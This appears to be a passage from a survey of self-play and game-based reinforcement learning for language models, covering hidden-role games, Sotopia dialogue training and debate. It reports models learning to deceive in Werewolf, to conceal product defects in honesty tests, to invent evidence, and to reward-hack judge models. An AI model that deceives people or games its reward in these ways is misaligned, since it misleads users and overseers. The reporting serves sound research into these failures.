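Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, object that a reward based only on the final result does not distinguish general reasoning from a trick that works in one game. A poker player who wins by remembering that a king beats a queen gets the same reward as one who wins by listing the cases and calculating the expected value of each, although only the second method would be useful in mathematics.

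Their solution is to have GPT-4 score the reasoning in a sample of the games and use the scores to change the advantage:

$$A_{\text{mod}}=A_{\text{game}}\,\varphi+\beta\,\psi$$

The score $\varphi$ ranges from 0 (reasoning tied to the game) to 1 (reasoning in general terms). The score $\psi$ ranges from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays consistent from turn to turn. With $\beta=0.2$, a win with an advantage of 0.6, $\varphi=0.5$ and $\psi=1$ has a modified advantage of 0.5.

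The multiplier does not quite do what Feng and colleagues want, because it also applies to losses. Losing with abstract reasoning ($\varphi=1$) brings the full penalty, while losing with a game-specific trick ($\varphi=0$) brings none. Since wins and losses balance out in self-play, $\varphi$ favours abstract reasoning only to the extent that it wins more often. The second term rewards good reasoning whatever the result, but it can add at most 0.2.

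Even so, the method beat SPIRAL when Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with both. Over the eight benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used, the averages work out at 33.1 before training, 37.5 with SPIRAL and 43.3 with the new method. Without $\psi$, the new method averaged 40.8. Some individual gains come from very few problems. The 2024 AIME score, for example, doubled from 10 to 20 per cent, or from three correct answers to six. Liu and colleagues reduced this kind of noise by averaging 32 attempts on each of the smaller competitions.

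The new method's average is still below the 44.5 that Liu and colleagues reported for SPIRAL, and SPIRAL gained less than half as much in this repeat as in the original. Feng and colleagues used about 30 GPU-hours per run, whereas Liu and colleagues used about 200 on faster processors, so the smaller gain is not necessarily a failed replication, but it does mean that the size of the gain depends heavily on the training set-up.

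Scoring the reasoning also requires a judge model, which games were supposed to make unnecessary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash largely agreed with GPT-4's scores, and five human annotators rated the trained model's reasoning as more abstract than SPIRAL's. This shows that different raters recognise the same style, but whether that style helps with other tasks has to be judged from the benchmark results.

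### Comparing training methods on dialogue games

The 15 games in *PLAYPEN* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025) are closer to conversation, and most depend on language. In its cooperative version of Taboo, one player describes a word without using certain related words, and the other tries to guess it. Other games involve describing an image or finding a way around a map. A program enforces the rules and scores the result. The overall score is the share of games played by the rules multiplied by the average quality of play in those games, so a model that follows the rules in 80 per cent of games, with an average quality of 50 in those games, scores 40.

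Horst and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on seven of the games and held out the other eight. They compared imitation of successful games, direct preference optimization (which trained the model on pairs of better and worse examples collected beforehand), and reinforcement learning on games the model played during training. Imitation improved play on new rounds of the training games but damaged other skills. Reinforcement learning gave more balanced improvements without that damage.

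Liu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Imitating expert games helped their base models but lowered the distilled reasoning model's average by 2.1 points, while self-play raised it by 1.4. An extensively trained model has more existing skill to lose when it imitates someone else's games. Reinforcement learning may disturb those skills less because it starts from the model's own output.

In these games, a player succeeds only if the other player understands, so the games reward clarity. But the other player is also a language model, which may understand hints that a person would miss.

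### Sutskever's objection

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks competitive self-play teaches too little. In November 2025 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that it had interested him because it offered a way to create models using computation alone, without data. But he called it "too narrow", useful only for negotiation, conflict, certain social skills and strategy. In his view, it survives in related forms, such as debate, or a judge model that a developer rewards for finding mistakes. (Some developers also have one copy of a model write problems for another to solve.)

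SPIRAL seems to contradict him, since a model that practised tic-tac-toe and poker improved at competition mathematics. But both can be right if the games mainly helped a base model use knowledge from pretraining. In that case, the mathematics still came from data, and a model that already reasons well has less to gain. Liu and colleagues also trained only models with at most 8 billion parameters, so their results provide little evidence about how much the largest models would gain.

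Self-play has produced modest results in negotiation, one of the skills Sutskever listed as things it should teach. After self-play on the negotiation game alone, Qwen3-4B-Base won 39.1 per cent of its negotiations against Gemini 2.0 Flash, up from 15.6 per cent. The model trained on all three games won 33.2 per cent, and an instruction-tuned model without SPIRAL training won 46.2 per cent. Training on negotiation alone also led to the lowest average score of the three games on the reasoning benchmarks, at 40.0, compared with 41.3 for tic-tac-toe and 43.4 for Kuhn poker.

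Mathematics benchmarks do not measure conversational skill, so a model could gain ten points on them without improving at it. Each problem comes complete in a single message and has one correct answer. The model never has to find out what someone wants, notice a misunderstanding or decide when to stop explaining.

One of the benchmarks that Cheng and colleagues used, MuTual, is a multiple-choice test of reasoning about conversations. After three rounds of Adversarial Taboo, LLaMA-2-7B's score rose from 50.9 to 55.3, but two rounds of training on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, raised it to 55.1 without any games. Baichuan-2-13B scored 57.8 after self-play and 58.4 after one round of Alpaca alone. On this test, training on the game helped about as much as training on Alpaca.

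## Experiments with hidden-role games played in conversation

In a hidden-role game, two teams compete, but most players don't know who is on which team. The best known is Werewolf, also called Mafia. In a six-player version, two werewolves who know each other play against four villagers who know only their own roles. Each night the werewolves kill a player. One villager, the Seer, learns whether a player of their choice is a werewolf, and another, the Witch, can save one victim and poison one player during the game. Each day the survivors speak in turn and then vote, and the player with the most votes dies. The villagers win when no werewolf is left, and the werewolves win once they are at least as numerous as the villagers.

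Hidden-role games come closer than any other kind of game to ordinary dialogue with a win condition. Players can say whatever they like, and the result depends heavily on whom the others believe. In Werewolf, for example, a Seer who has found a werewolf gains nothing until other villagers vote the same way. Yet a program can determine the winner by counting the survivors. For this reason, *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) presents 22 games scored by rules, six of them with hidden roles, as an alternative to judge models.

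The proofs for two-player games only partly apply here. If the villagers could agree on a joint plan before the game, the two teams would in effect be two players, and von Neumann's theorem would apply. Copies of one model can learn such a plan through self-play, but the plan may fail if even one teammate doesn't know it.

Small untrained models play these games badly. In a tournament among ten models, Qwen3-1.7B cast only 16 per cent of its daytime votes as a villager for a werewolf, compared with 77 per cent for GPT-5-mini and the 43 per cent that random voting would give. Stronger models have trouble keeping secrets. In Chameleon, four citizens know a secret word and a fifth player, the Chameleon, doesn't. Everyone gives a one-word clue, then they discuss and vote. A Chameleon who is caught can still win by guessing the word. GPT-5-mini never gave the word as its clue, but it named the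 word in the discussion in 70 per cent of its games, because it explained its suspicions by showing how the clues fitted the word.

He, Zhou and Sap also had models play themselves and write strategy notes for later games, without changing the models' weights. Notes from ten games of Werewolf raised GPT-5-mini's win rate as the werewolves from 37 to 67 per cent. Notes pooled from several games gave no clear average improvement.

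### Rewards for messages and single decisions

A win tells a model little about which of its messages helped. Sarkar, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this in a version of the video game Among Us, in which four crewmates try to identify one imposter. After every message, the program asked each living crewmate whom they would vote for. Training made the correct answer more likely, which taught the model to listen. It also rewarded the speaker for changing the other crewmates' answers:

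$$r_t=B_t-B_{t'},\qquad B_t=\sum_{k}\pi^k(q\mid\tau_t^k)$$

Here $q$ is a vote for the true imposter, $\pi^k(q\mid\tau_t^k)$ is the probability that crewmate $k$ assigns to that vote given everything it has seen and heard, and $t'$ is the time of the previous survey. If a message raises three crewmates' probabilities from 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, its reward is 0.6.

The full method won twice as often as ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from training in listening, and the speaking reward added relatively little. This reward depends on whether the other players reach the right conclusion, regardless of whether the message is true, and the trained crewmates often invented evidence against the real imposter.

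When Sarkar and colleagues trained all the crewmates together, the crewmates sometimes stopped talking and voted out the only player who spoke, the imposter. They won almost every game this way at first, but the strategy would fail if the imposter knew about it or if any crewmate was unfamiliar with it. The researchers prevented this silence by keeping one crewmate's model fixed throughout training.

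Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent KTO*, trained models on nine-player Werewolf by labelling single decisions as acceptable or not. The models first imitated games that 17 experienced players had annotated with their reasoning. They then played against a varied pool of other models, and the researchers labelled their actions and speeches. They used rules of thumb to approve some actions, for example when the Witch poisoned a werewolf. They counted it against a speech if the group then voted out the speaker, and they used GPT-4o to check speeches for factual errors. The resulting model won 58 per cent of its games against one trained on labels based only on the result of each game. But like the extra rewards in Dota 2, the labels depend on human knowledge of good play.

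The same researchers compared varied opponents with self-play, using a 14-billion-parameter model and 20,000 training examples for each method.

| Win rate against | Trained with varied opponents | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 44% |
| An earlier Werewolf program | 45% | 29% |
| The imitation model | 52% | 62% |

The self-play model did better only against the imitation model, and it had been trained on that model's games against itself. Self-play and training against varied opponents were even when their models played each other. The varied training pool included GPT-4o and the earlier program, so the table shows that self-play prepared the model poorly for different opponents, but it does not show that varied training prepared the model for opponents it had never met.

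A 72-billion-parameter version also played against teams of experienced human players and won 12 of 20 games, but with so few games its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 78 per cent. When asked whether each of the other players was human, people were right about this model 48.9 per cent of the time, compared with 76.6 per cent for GPT-4o. They were right 53.0 per cent of the time about a model that had only the imitation stage of training, so most of the full model's resemblance to human players came from imitating them.

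### Training on wins and losses alone

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, tested how much a model can learn from the result of the game, without labels for single messages. They trained Qwen3-4B on three games:

- Werewolf, in the six-player version described above.
- Undercover, in which four players share a secret word, two others have a related word, and nobody knows which group they are in.
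- Insider, in which players ask yes-or-no questions to find a secret word that one of them already knows.

The researchers held out three other games: Chameleon, Spyfall and Resistance. In Spyfall, a spy has to hide that they don't know a location everyone else knows. In Resistance, two spies try to sabotage a team's missions.

The model first imitated the winners' turns in 292 games played by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B. During reinforcement learning, it played one seat, with frozen copies of the imitation model as teammates. Gemma-3-27B, a much stronger player at the start, controlled the other team. The program played each deal of roles eight times and used the average result as the baseline. SPIRAL had used a running average for each seat instead. If the model won two of the eight games, each win had three times the weight of each loss. If it won or lost all eight, the results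 did not change the model. A KL penalty kept it close to the imitation model.

For the tests, the trained model controlled a whole team against Gemma-3-27B:

| Win rate | Trained games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| With strategy notes by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |

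Imitation improved scores only on the games it covered, whereas reinforcement learning also improved them on games the model had never practised. The 1.7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 reached about the same level on the trained games, but reinforcement learning raised their scores on held-out games by only 4 and 7 points, respectively.

Every repeat of the experiment improved performance on the trained games. The held-out figure of 54.4 per cent is closer to a best case, because He and colleagues chose the stage of training with the highest held-out score. A second run with the same settings peaked at 51.4 per cent after 60 updates and had fallen to 38.1 per cent by update 180, slightly below the untrained model. Ten runs with half as many games per update averaged 45.8 per cent at the end. A developer who repeated the experiment would therefore probably see a held-out score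 about six points above imitation, rather than fifteen.

The held-out games also belong to the same family as the trained ones. In a wider tournament of 17 games, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 42 Elo points, but the improvement came from the hidden-role games. Its results in games of simple strategic choice, bluffing and alliance-building did not change significantly.

### One seat, a whole team or both sides

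He and colleagues also trained the same imitation model in two other ways. In one, the learner controlled every seat on its team and played against Gemma-3-27B. In the other, self-play, it controlled both teams.

| Seats the learner controlled | Trained games, early | Trained games, update 180 | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 68.1% (update 40) | 81.1% | 54.4% (update 180) |
| One whole team | 67.5% (update 60) | 80.3% | 46.7% (update 120) |
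| Both teams | 68.6% (update 40) | Collapsed near update 90 | 42.8% (update 40) |

At first, self-play matched the one-seat method against Gemma-3-27B, although it had not trained against that opponent. Near update 90, however, the model being trained started producing text until it hit the length limit, and restarting the run did not help. All twelve one-seat runs of the same model finished without a collapse.

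The difference in stability is more convincing than the differences in held-out scores. The ten smaller one-seat runs averaged 43.0 per cent on the held-out games after 60 updates, about the same as self-play after 40. The whole-team result also falls within the range of those ten runs.

The result seems to conflict with SPIRAL, in which self-play taught more than fixed opponents did. One likely reason is that SPIRAL's games had two players and no teammates. Copies on the same team can develop private habits that help them win together, like the silent crewmates in Among Us, and a frozen teammate makes such habits less useful. The fixed opponent, Gemma-3-27B, also suited the learner. It was much stronger, but the untrained model already beat it in a third of games, so the learner had wins to learn from and plenty of room to improve. SPIRAL also began with base models that still had to learn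 to complete a game, whereas this model had already imitated good players. He and colleagues did not vary these conditions separately, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most.

### Why self-play stalls

In self-play on Werewolf, one team wins every game, even if both play terribly. *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a problem for training on wins and losses. The researchers first trained the model on conversations between human experts to give it good habits, and stopped training when reward hacking became severe.

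*Breaking the Impasse* examines a different problem in three two-player conversational games: Don't Say It, a negotiation, and a dispute over how to split a sum of money. In the negotiation, the self-play reward and game length developed normally, but the model's win rate against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0, collapsed. The model had settled into habits that almost always produced the same result, so advantages fell almost to zero and the model had little to learn from.

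The paper measures the variety of results with

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{o}p_o\log p_o$$

where $p_o$ is the share of games that end in a win, a draw or a loss. The value is 1 if all three are equally common, and about 0.1 if one of them makes up 98 per cent of games and the others 1 per cent each. When $H$ is low and the average reward has stopped changing, the method makes the common result less attractive. Suppose the player in one seat nearly always loses and has an average reward of −0.9. A further loss has an advantage of only −0.1. At full strength, the method compares that loss with the best average this seat has ever had, say 0.2, and the advantage becomes −1.2. Training then pushes the model away from what it has been doing.

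With this change, a 4-billion-parameter model won 32 per cent of negotiations against three outside models, compared with 17 per cent using SPIRAL's method. In Don't Say It, it won 57 per cent of games, compared with 46 per cent. But identical results don't always mean that learning has failed. Two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, and the change would push them away from perfect play. It is also unclear whether the change would have prevented the failure of He and colleagues' self-play run, in which the visible symptom was runaway text.

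### Coordination and deception

The one-seat model from He and colleagues improved in different ways on the two sides of the game. In the games it was trained on, the share of the majority's votes that went to a hidden opponent rose from 63 per cent after imitation to 82 per cent after 180 updates of reinforcement learning. In the held-out games, it rose from 47 to 64 per cent. Seers in Werewolf announced what they had learned in 63 per cent of their speeches, up from 35 per cent. All the villagers voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 test games, up from 15 after imitation alone, and they won 36 of those 37.

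Tests against Qwen3.8-27B, a model absent from training, show which of these improvements carried over:

| Win rate over all six games | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Majority side, against Gemma-3-27B | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority side, against Qwen3.8-27B | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden side, against Gemma-3-27B | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden side, against Qwen3.8-27B | 37.5% | 37.5% |

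Sharing information and voting together work against any opponent, but the success of a deception depends on the listener, and the model had learned which deceptions worked on Gemma-3-27B.

The kind of deception changed too. A judge model labelled the speeches without information about which stage of training they came from. Hidden players accused someone they knew to be innocent in 22 per cent of speeches after imitation, 34 per cent after 180 updates and 40 per cent after 240. Leaving out Undercover, statements of fact that they knew to be false fell from 13 to 8 and then 7 per cent. A remark that someone seems suspicious is harder for other players to disprove than a false claim about a vote.

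To see whether this shift extended beyond games, the researchers used the dialogues that Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) developed in *AI-LieDar*. In these, a model has a goal that conflicts with honesty, such as selling a product with a known defect, and a simulated person asks about exactly that. A partial lie conceals the problem or evades the question, while a falsification contradicts the facts. Su and colleagues found that their automatic evaluator agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 85 per cent of cases. He and colleagues used a different model for the simulated person and the judge, so their figures allow comparison only between stages of their own training:

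| Share of dialogues | Truthful | Partial lie | Falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 updates | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

After reinforcement learning, the model told fewer outright lies but concealed and evaded instead, so its overall truthfulness did not change significantly. Counting only false statements would have made the model seem more honest, even though a customer who isn't told about a defect may be no better off than one who is told there is none.

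### The effects of longer training

Between updates 180 and 240, the win rate on the trained games rose from 81.1 to 85.6 per cent, while the held-out rate fell from 54.4 to 44.7 per cent. Most of this drop came from the hidden roles. In Resistance, a spy has to play a "fail" card to sabotage a mission. The trained spies did so on 98 per cent of missions at update 180 but only 60 per cent at update 240, and their wins fell from 52 to 27 out of 60. Chameleons who were caught guessed the secret word 92 per cent of the time at update 180 but only 37 per cent at update 240, and one guessed its own clue.

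At update 120, about half of the model's speeches were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 19 per cent after imitation, but this habit later faded. Villagers repeated their Seer's accusation word for word, which helped them vote together. In one game, a villager called Shirley repeated the warning that two players were "pushing for Shirley to be targeted", referring to herself by name. This is a mild form of language drift, in which the players used ordinary English as a voting signal. A judge model rated their speech less believable while the copying lasted.

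### How much a win can teach

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, are less hopeful about rewarding only the result. They trained a model separately in each of six games, where it played one seat among fixed models and received a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended near 0.38. In Avalon, a relative of Resistance, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39, and in a shorter version of Werewolf it ended roughly where it began. They explain that the result is a poor guide to whether a vote was sensible, because a player can vote sensibly and lose or vote foolishly and win.

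The Assassin in Avalon was an exception. If the evil team loses the missions, the Assassin can still win the game for them by identifying Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil. A model trained only as the Assassin improved steadily, and its replies became shorter, often just brief agreement until the final guess. A single decision often settles the game for this role, so the result is much better evidence of whether that decision was right.

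Zhang and colleagues then rewarded specific skills. When they rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for working out players' teams from a transcript of Avalon, its accuracy rose from 55 to 78 per cent. For persuasion, they had the other players vote on a proposed team before and after reading the model's message. The share of final votes that matched the model's goal rose by 21 percentage points. Finally, they trained a whole team together with rewards for both skills, and its win rate in six-player Werewolf rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 100. In the nine-player game, the trained villagers won between 72 and 96 per cent of games against nine models playing the werewolves.

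These experiments don't show that the extra rewards were necessary, because the final experiment changed both the reward and the number of seats that learned. He and colleagues' whole-team run was rewarded mainly for the result, and it won 80 per cent of the time on the games it was trained on. Their model had first imitated good players, and it replayed each deal eight times, which reduces the noise that Zhang and colleagues blame. It seems likely that rewarding wins can train a model that already plays competently, while a weaker one needs more specific feedback.

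Zhang and colleagues also collected 178 ratings of complete games from raters who did not know which version was playing. On a five-point scale, the rating for overall quality rose from 1.43 before training to 2.52 after. The rating for how human the play seemed rose only from 1.64 to 2.00, and this difference was not statistically significant in matched games. Zhang and colleagues attribute the ratings to invited people, but in one check they treat the model Qwen3.7-Plus as the evaluator of the 74 matched pairs, so a language model may have supplied most of the ratings.

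## Experiments with conversations scored by a judge model

A program can determine who won a game of Werewolf by counting the survivors, but no similar count can score a conversation in which one friend tries to make up with another. Researchers who train models on such conversations usually have a judge model read the transcript and score it. The model in training can then raise its score either by conversing better or by learning what the judge scores highly, so it matters whether anyone has checked the improvement without relying on that judge.

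### Sotopia

Much of this work uses Sotopia, a collection of role-playing scenarios that Xuhui Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each of two characters has a background, a secret and a private goal, and the goals often conflict. In one scenario, Mia wants space and sunlight for her tomato plants, while Isabella wants to keep the squash plants that have spread into the same space. At the end, a judge model scores each character on seven criteria:

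| Criteria | Range |
|---|---|
| Goal completion, believability, knowledge gained | 0 to 10 |
| Relationship, financial benefit | −5 to 5 |
| Keeping secrets, following social rules | −10 to 0 |

The benchmark has 90 scenarios, and researchers often report separate results for 14 difficult ones.

### Dividing a score among turns

A single score for a whole conversation gives little guidance about which lines helped. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to give each line of a finished conversation a weight between 0 and 1 for its contribution. The line's reward is its weight times the conversation's score, so a line with a weight of 0.5 in a conversation that scored 9 earns 4.5. The researchers calculated these rewards for goal completion, relationship and knowledge, put them on a common scale and averaged them. A second network learned to predict this average from only the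 conversation so far, so that it could score new lines during training.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It first imitated conversations that GPT-4o had held with itself, then learned from the predicted rewards one line at a time. They also tried other ways of dividing the score. In the tests below, the partner was a model trained only by imitation, and GPT-4o was the judge.

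| Training | Goal score on the difficult scenarios |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.76 |
| Every line gets the full score | 5.61 |
| One chosen line gets the full score | 6.64 |
| The lines share the score, with weights that sum to 1 | 6.74 |
| Each line gets its own weight from 0 to 1 | 7.21 |
| The same, with relationship and knowledge added | 7.81 |

Giving every line the full score left the model worse than imitation alone, because a careless remark received the same score as the one that won the other character over. The trained model also scored only 6.69 when the judge that produced the labels could not see how the conversation continued. Rewarding the relationship score alone raised the goal score to 7.24, slightly more than rewarding the goal score itself did. Friendliness may help characters get what they want, or the judge may give a pleasant conversation high marks for everything.

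The gains were smaller in human ratings than in GPT-4o's. The full method beat Sotopia-π, an earlier method based on imitation, by 0.97 points in GPT-4o's ratings and 0.48 in human ratings. Adding relationship and knowledge to the goal reward raised the score by 0.60 points in GPT-4o's ratings but only 0.09 in human ratings. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model was not reward hacking, partly because the gains also held with five different judges and five different partners. The human ratings support some real improvement over the earlier method but give little reason to think the extra criteria helped.

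Weighting each line separately ignores how lines work together. *SAVOIR* (2026) instead uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among its contributors. A line's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the expected result, over every possible order of adding the lines. Suppose a character can expect a goal score of 2 if she neither apologises nor asks for a favour, 3 if she only apologises, 4 if she only asks, and 9 if she does both. The apology adds 1 on its own and 5 after the request, so its value is 3. The request adds 2 on its own and 6 after the apology, so its value is 4. The two values add up to the total gain of 7.

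### Two methods called SocialRL

In 2026 two groups independently used the name SocialRL for methods that treat this problem in opposite ways. In *SocialRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a judge model score every turn as well as the final result. The judge uses six criteria, including progress towards the goal, sensitivity to the other person and staying in character. For each criterion, it writes two to four yes-or-no questions suited to the situation, and the score is the share of questions the turn passes. Rapport gets more weight early in the conversation, and the goal gets more in the middle. Each turn's reward is 0.3 times the weighted average of its scores, and the last turn also earns the score for the final result.

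A value network then estimates how much reward is still to come from each point in the conversation. If $R_t$ is the reward for turn $t$ and $V(s_t)$ is the estimate just before that turn, the turn's advantage is

$$A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=R_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $\lambda$, here 0.95, controls how far later surprises affect earlier turns. Suppose a turn earns 0.2 and the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.8. With no discounting, $\delta_t$ is 0.5, so the turn gets credit for improving the character's prospects as well as for its own score.

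The researchers trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models' goal scores rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points across four benchmarks. However, the rewards for single turns can add up to 3 over ten turns, before discounting, and a conversation can end as soon as the character reaches the goal. A model might therefore earn more by taking longer to succeed.

One of the paper's examples shows how much a score can depend on the judge's interpretation of a goal. Ethan wants Benjamin to play a board game faster without spoiling the mood. When the untrained model played Ethan, Benjamin suggested a one-minute limit, and the judge gave Ethan a goal score of 0 because Ethan had not proposed the solution. The trained model suggested a timer, accepted Benjamin's offer of ninety seconds and scored 1. In that conversation Benjamin also asked Ethan to keep enforcing the rule, so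 its effect may have lasted longer. But a person who only wanted a faster game might have been happy with either outcome.

People rated 100 of the conversations, and their ratings correlated at 0.93 with the judge's goal scores and 0.95 with its relationship scores. The judge and the people ranked the conversations similarly, but the judge could still have scored the trained model too high. In the *Sotopia-RL* ratings, the correlation was 0.87 for the full method, yet GPT-4o's average score was almost two points higher than the human average. Separate human scores for the trained and untrained models would be a better test of the gain.

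In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to represent a client in six tasks, including Deal or No Deal, price haggling and scheduling a meeting. Rules, rather than a judge model, compute a single reward from the final agreement, and a value network estimates how each step changed the client's prospects. In three of the tasks, the reward rises fastest near a reference deal that is fair to both sides. If that deal is worth half the maximum to the client, improving the result from 0.5 to 0.6 of the maximum adds 0.14 to the reward, while improving it from 0.9 to 1.0 adds only 0.05.

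Training a separate model for each task raised the average score from 0.389 to 0.619, close to GPT-4.1's 0.625 but below GPT-5.5's 0.708. After training, 78 per cent of buyers' opening offers were below their target price, up from 3 per cent. The scores don't depend on a judge's judgement, but they measure only the client's gain, so a negotiator who misled the other side would score as well as one who got the same deal honestly.

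### One model in every role

OMAR, the method in *One Model, All Roles*, trains one model by having it play all the participants at once. On each turn, the model writes a line for every participant, and all the lines then become part of the shared transcript. A Sotopia conversation ends when a character reaches their goal or leaves, or after five turns each. GPT-5 then scores each character on the seven criteria, and the combined score is that character's reward.

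The researchers don't use the average reward of the participants as a baseline, because the participants affect one another's results. They use a value network instead and assign credit in two stages:

1. They treat each turn as a single step and calculate its advantage with the formula above, using the value network's estimate at the turn's last token.
2. They treat that advantage as a reward at the end of the turn and apply the same kind of calculation to the tokens within it.

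In a conversation with five turns of 100 tokens each, the final score passes back through the five turns, and each turn's advantage then passes back through that turn's 100 tokens. Passing the score back through all 500 tokens at once gave much noisier estimates.

When two characters want opposite things, one character's gain is often the other's loss, so average scores in self-play may not rise even if the model improves. The researchers therefore had the trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model hold 100 conversations with its untrained version. The trained model scored moderately higher on the Sotopia criteria they reported. It did better still on five criteria outside the reward, including empathy, persuasion and willingness to compromise. A model trained with *Sotopia-RL* scored lower against the same untrained opponent.

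The researchers take the gains on the five new criteria as evidence that social skills emerged without direct supervision. But compromise often earns partial credit for the goal, as they point out, so the reward did encourage it. GPT-5 supplied the training scores and a chat version of GPT-5 did all the evaluation, so no people independently checked the results.

The judge may also reward promises that the model never has to keep. In one example, Alex wants fried chicken and Sam wants to eat healthily. The trained model, playing Alex, proposes fried chicken tonight and promises a trip to a salad bar tomorrow. The conversation ends before tomorrow, so the judge can reward the promise but can't check whether Alex keeps it. Cicero's planning in Diplomacy had a similar weakness.

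The researchers also used OMAR on Werewolf, where rules determine the winner, and the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55 to 72 per cent. Training was fragile in both settings. A poor line could earn credit because the conversation happened to end well, and the models began to repeat instructions, mix languages and copy other players. The researchers started with good examples, stopped training early, and had GPT-5 check that each line was natural, showed some reasoning and had the right format. A turn that failed got a turn-level reward of zero, so a judge model influenced the Werewolf training too. The researchers say that training failed easily without these measures, and that reward hacking remained a problem with them.

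Combining several criteria into one reward can also hide a trade-off between them. He and colleagues trained their hidden-role players on wins and losses, then scored them on the Sotopia criteria. Training raised goal scores by 0.4 to 0.8 points but lowered believability by 0.8 to 1.6, mainly because players copied one another's speeches.

### One model that sets its own tasks

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, the two players are a Challenger that writes instructions and a Solver that answers them. Both are the same model with different prompts. A reward model scores the answers, and the Challenger tries to find instructions on which the Solver does badly. If $V(q)$ is the average score of the answers to instruction $q$, and $\bar V$ is the average over all the instructions in the batch, then

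$$A_{\text{Solver}}(q,a)=R(q,a)-V(q),\qquad A_{\text{Challenger}}(q)=\bar V-V(q)$$

where $R(q,a)$ is the score of answer $a$. Suppose the answers to one instruction average 0.8 and those to another average 0.2. The Challenger's advantages are −0.3 and 0.3, so it learns to write more instructions like the second.

A Challenger can defeat a Solver most easily by writing nonsense. A KL penalty discourages this by keeping the Challenger close to ordinary text, but it was not always enough. With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most instructions in Python code, regardless of the task. The researchers then had the model from before self-play grade each instruction and answer on a seven-point scale for clarity and usefulness. They added this grade to both players' rewards, so both lost points for nonsense. The game was no longer zero-sum, but they found that training could continue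 more or less indefinitely.

The Challenger's instructions still became strange. After 500 rounds it asked how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones, but after 1,000 it asked for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres with the air from one scuba tank, and after 1,500 for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. Other methods aim for instructions of medium difficulty. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes two. One rewards the Challenger when the Solver's success rate is in an intermediate range, and the other rewards a particular amount of variation among the answers. An impossible task earns little under either rule, because the Solver always fails.

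The researchers tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on AlpacaEval, a set of about 800 instructions. GPT-4o compared the model's answers with those of the original model. Because of ties, the original model would win only a third of comparisons with itself.

| Win rate against the original model | Starting from the original model | Starting from the model trained on existing instructions |
|---|---|---|
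| Reinforcement learning on existing instructions | 40.9% | – |
| Self-play without the quality grade | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| Self-play with the quality grade | 40.6% | 43.1% |

Self-play nearly matched training on existing instructions. Adding self-play after that training gained 2.2 points, but each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so some of the gain may be due to chance. On Vicuna, a subset of 80 mostly conversational questions, the win rate rose from 28.7 to 46.3 per cent. The win rate fell on Koala, a subset of typical requests to chatbots, which the researchers attribute to the Challenger's tidy, structured style. A later conference version of *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* also reports improvement in mathematics and coding.

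GPT-4o was not involved in training, so it is a more independent judge than the one used for OMAR, but it is still a language model. The method is data-free only in that nobody supplies the instructions, and the reward model was trained on preference data. The choice of reward model made a large difference. With the reward model that led to the Python answers, higher training rewards did not improve AlpacaEval results. Each exchange has only one instruction and one answer, so the Solver never has to handle a reply.

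### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise models on questions too hard for a judge to answer alone. Two copies of a model defend different answers, and the judge decides which is right. One copy wins when the other loses, so any question with two candidate answers becomes a zero-sum game.

The argument for debate is that an honest debater can lead the judge to a flaw small enough to check. Suppose one debater gives a false total for a list of 1,024 numbers, and the judge can check only one number. The other debater asks for the totals of the two halves. If these add up to the false total, at least one of them must be wrong. The debaters then split the wrong half in the same way, and after ten splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. In an idealised debate with perfect debaters, a judge with limited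 time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. By checking a single answer without a debate, the same judge could settle only problems in NP, whose solutions come with a proof that is quick to check.

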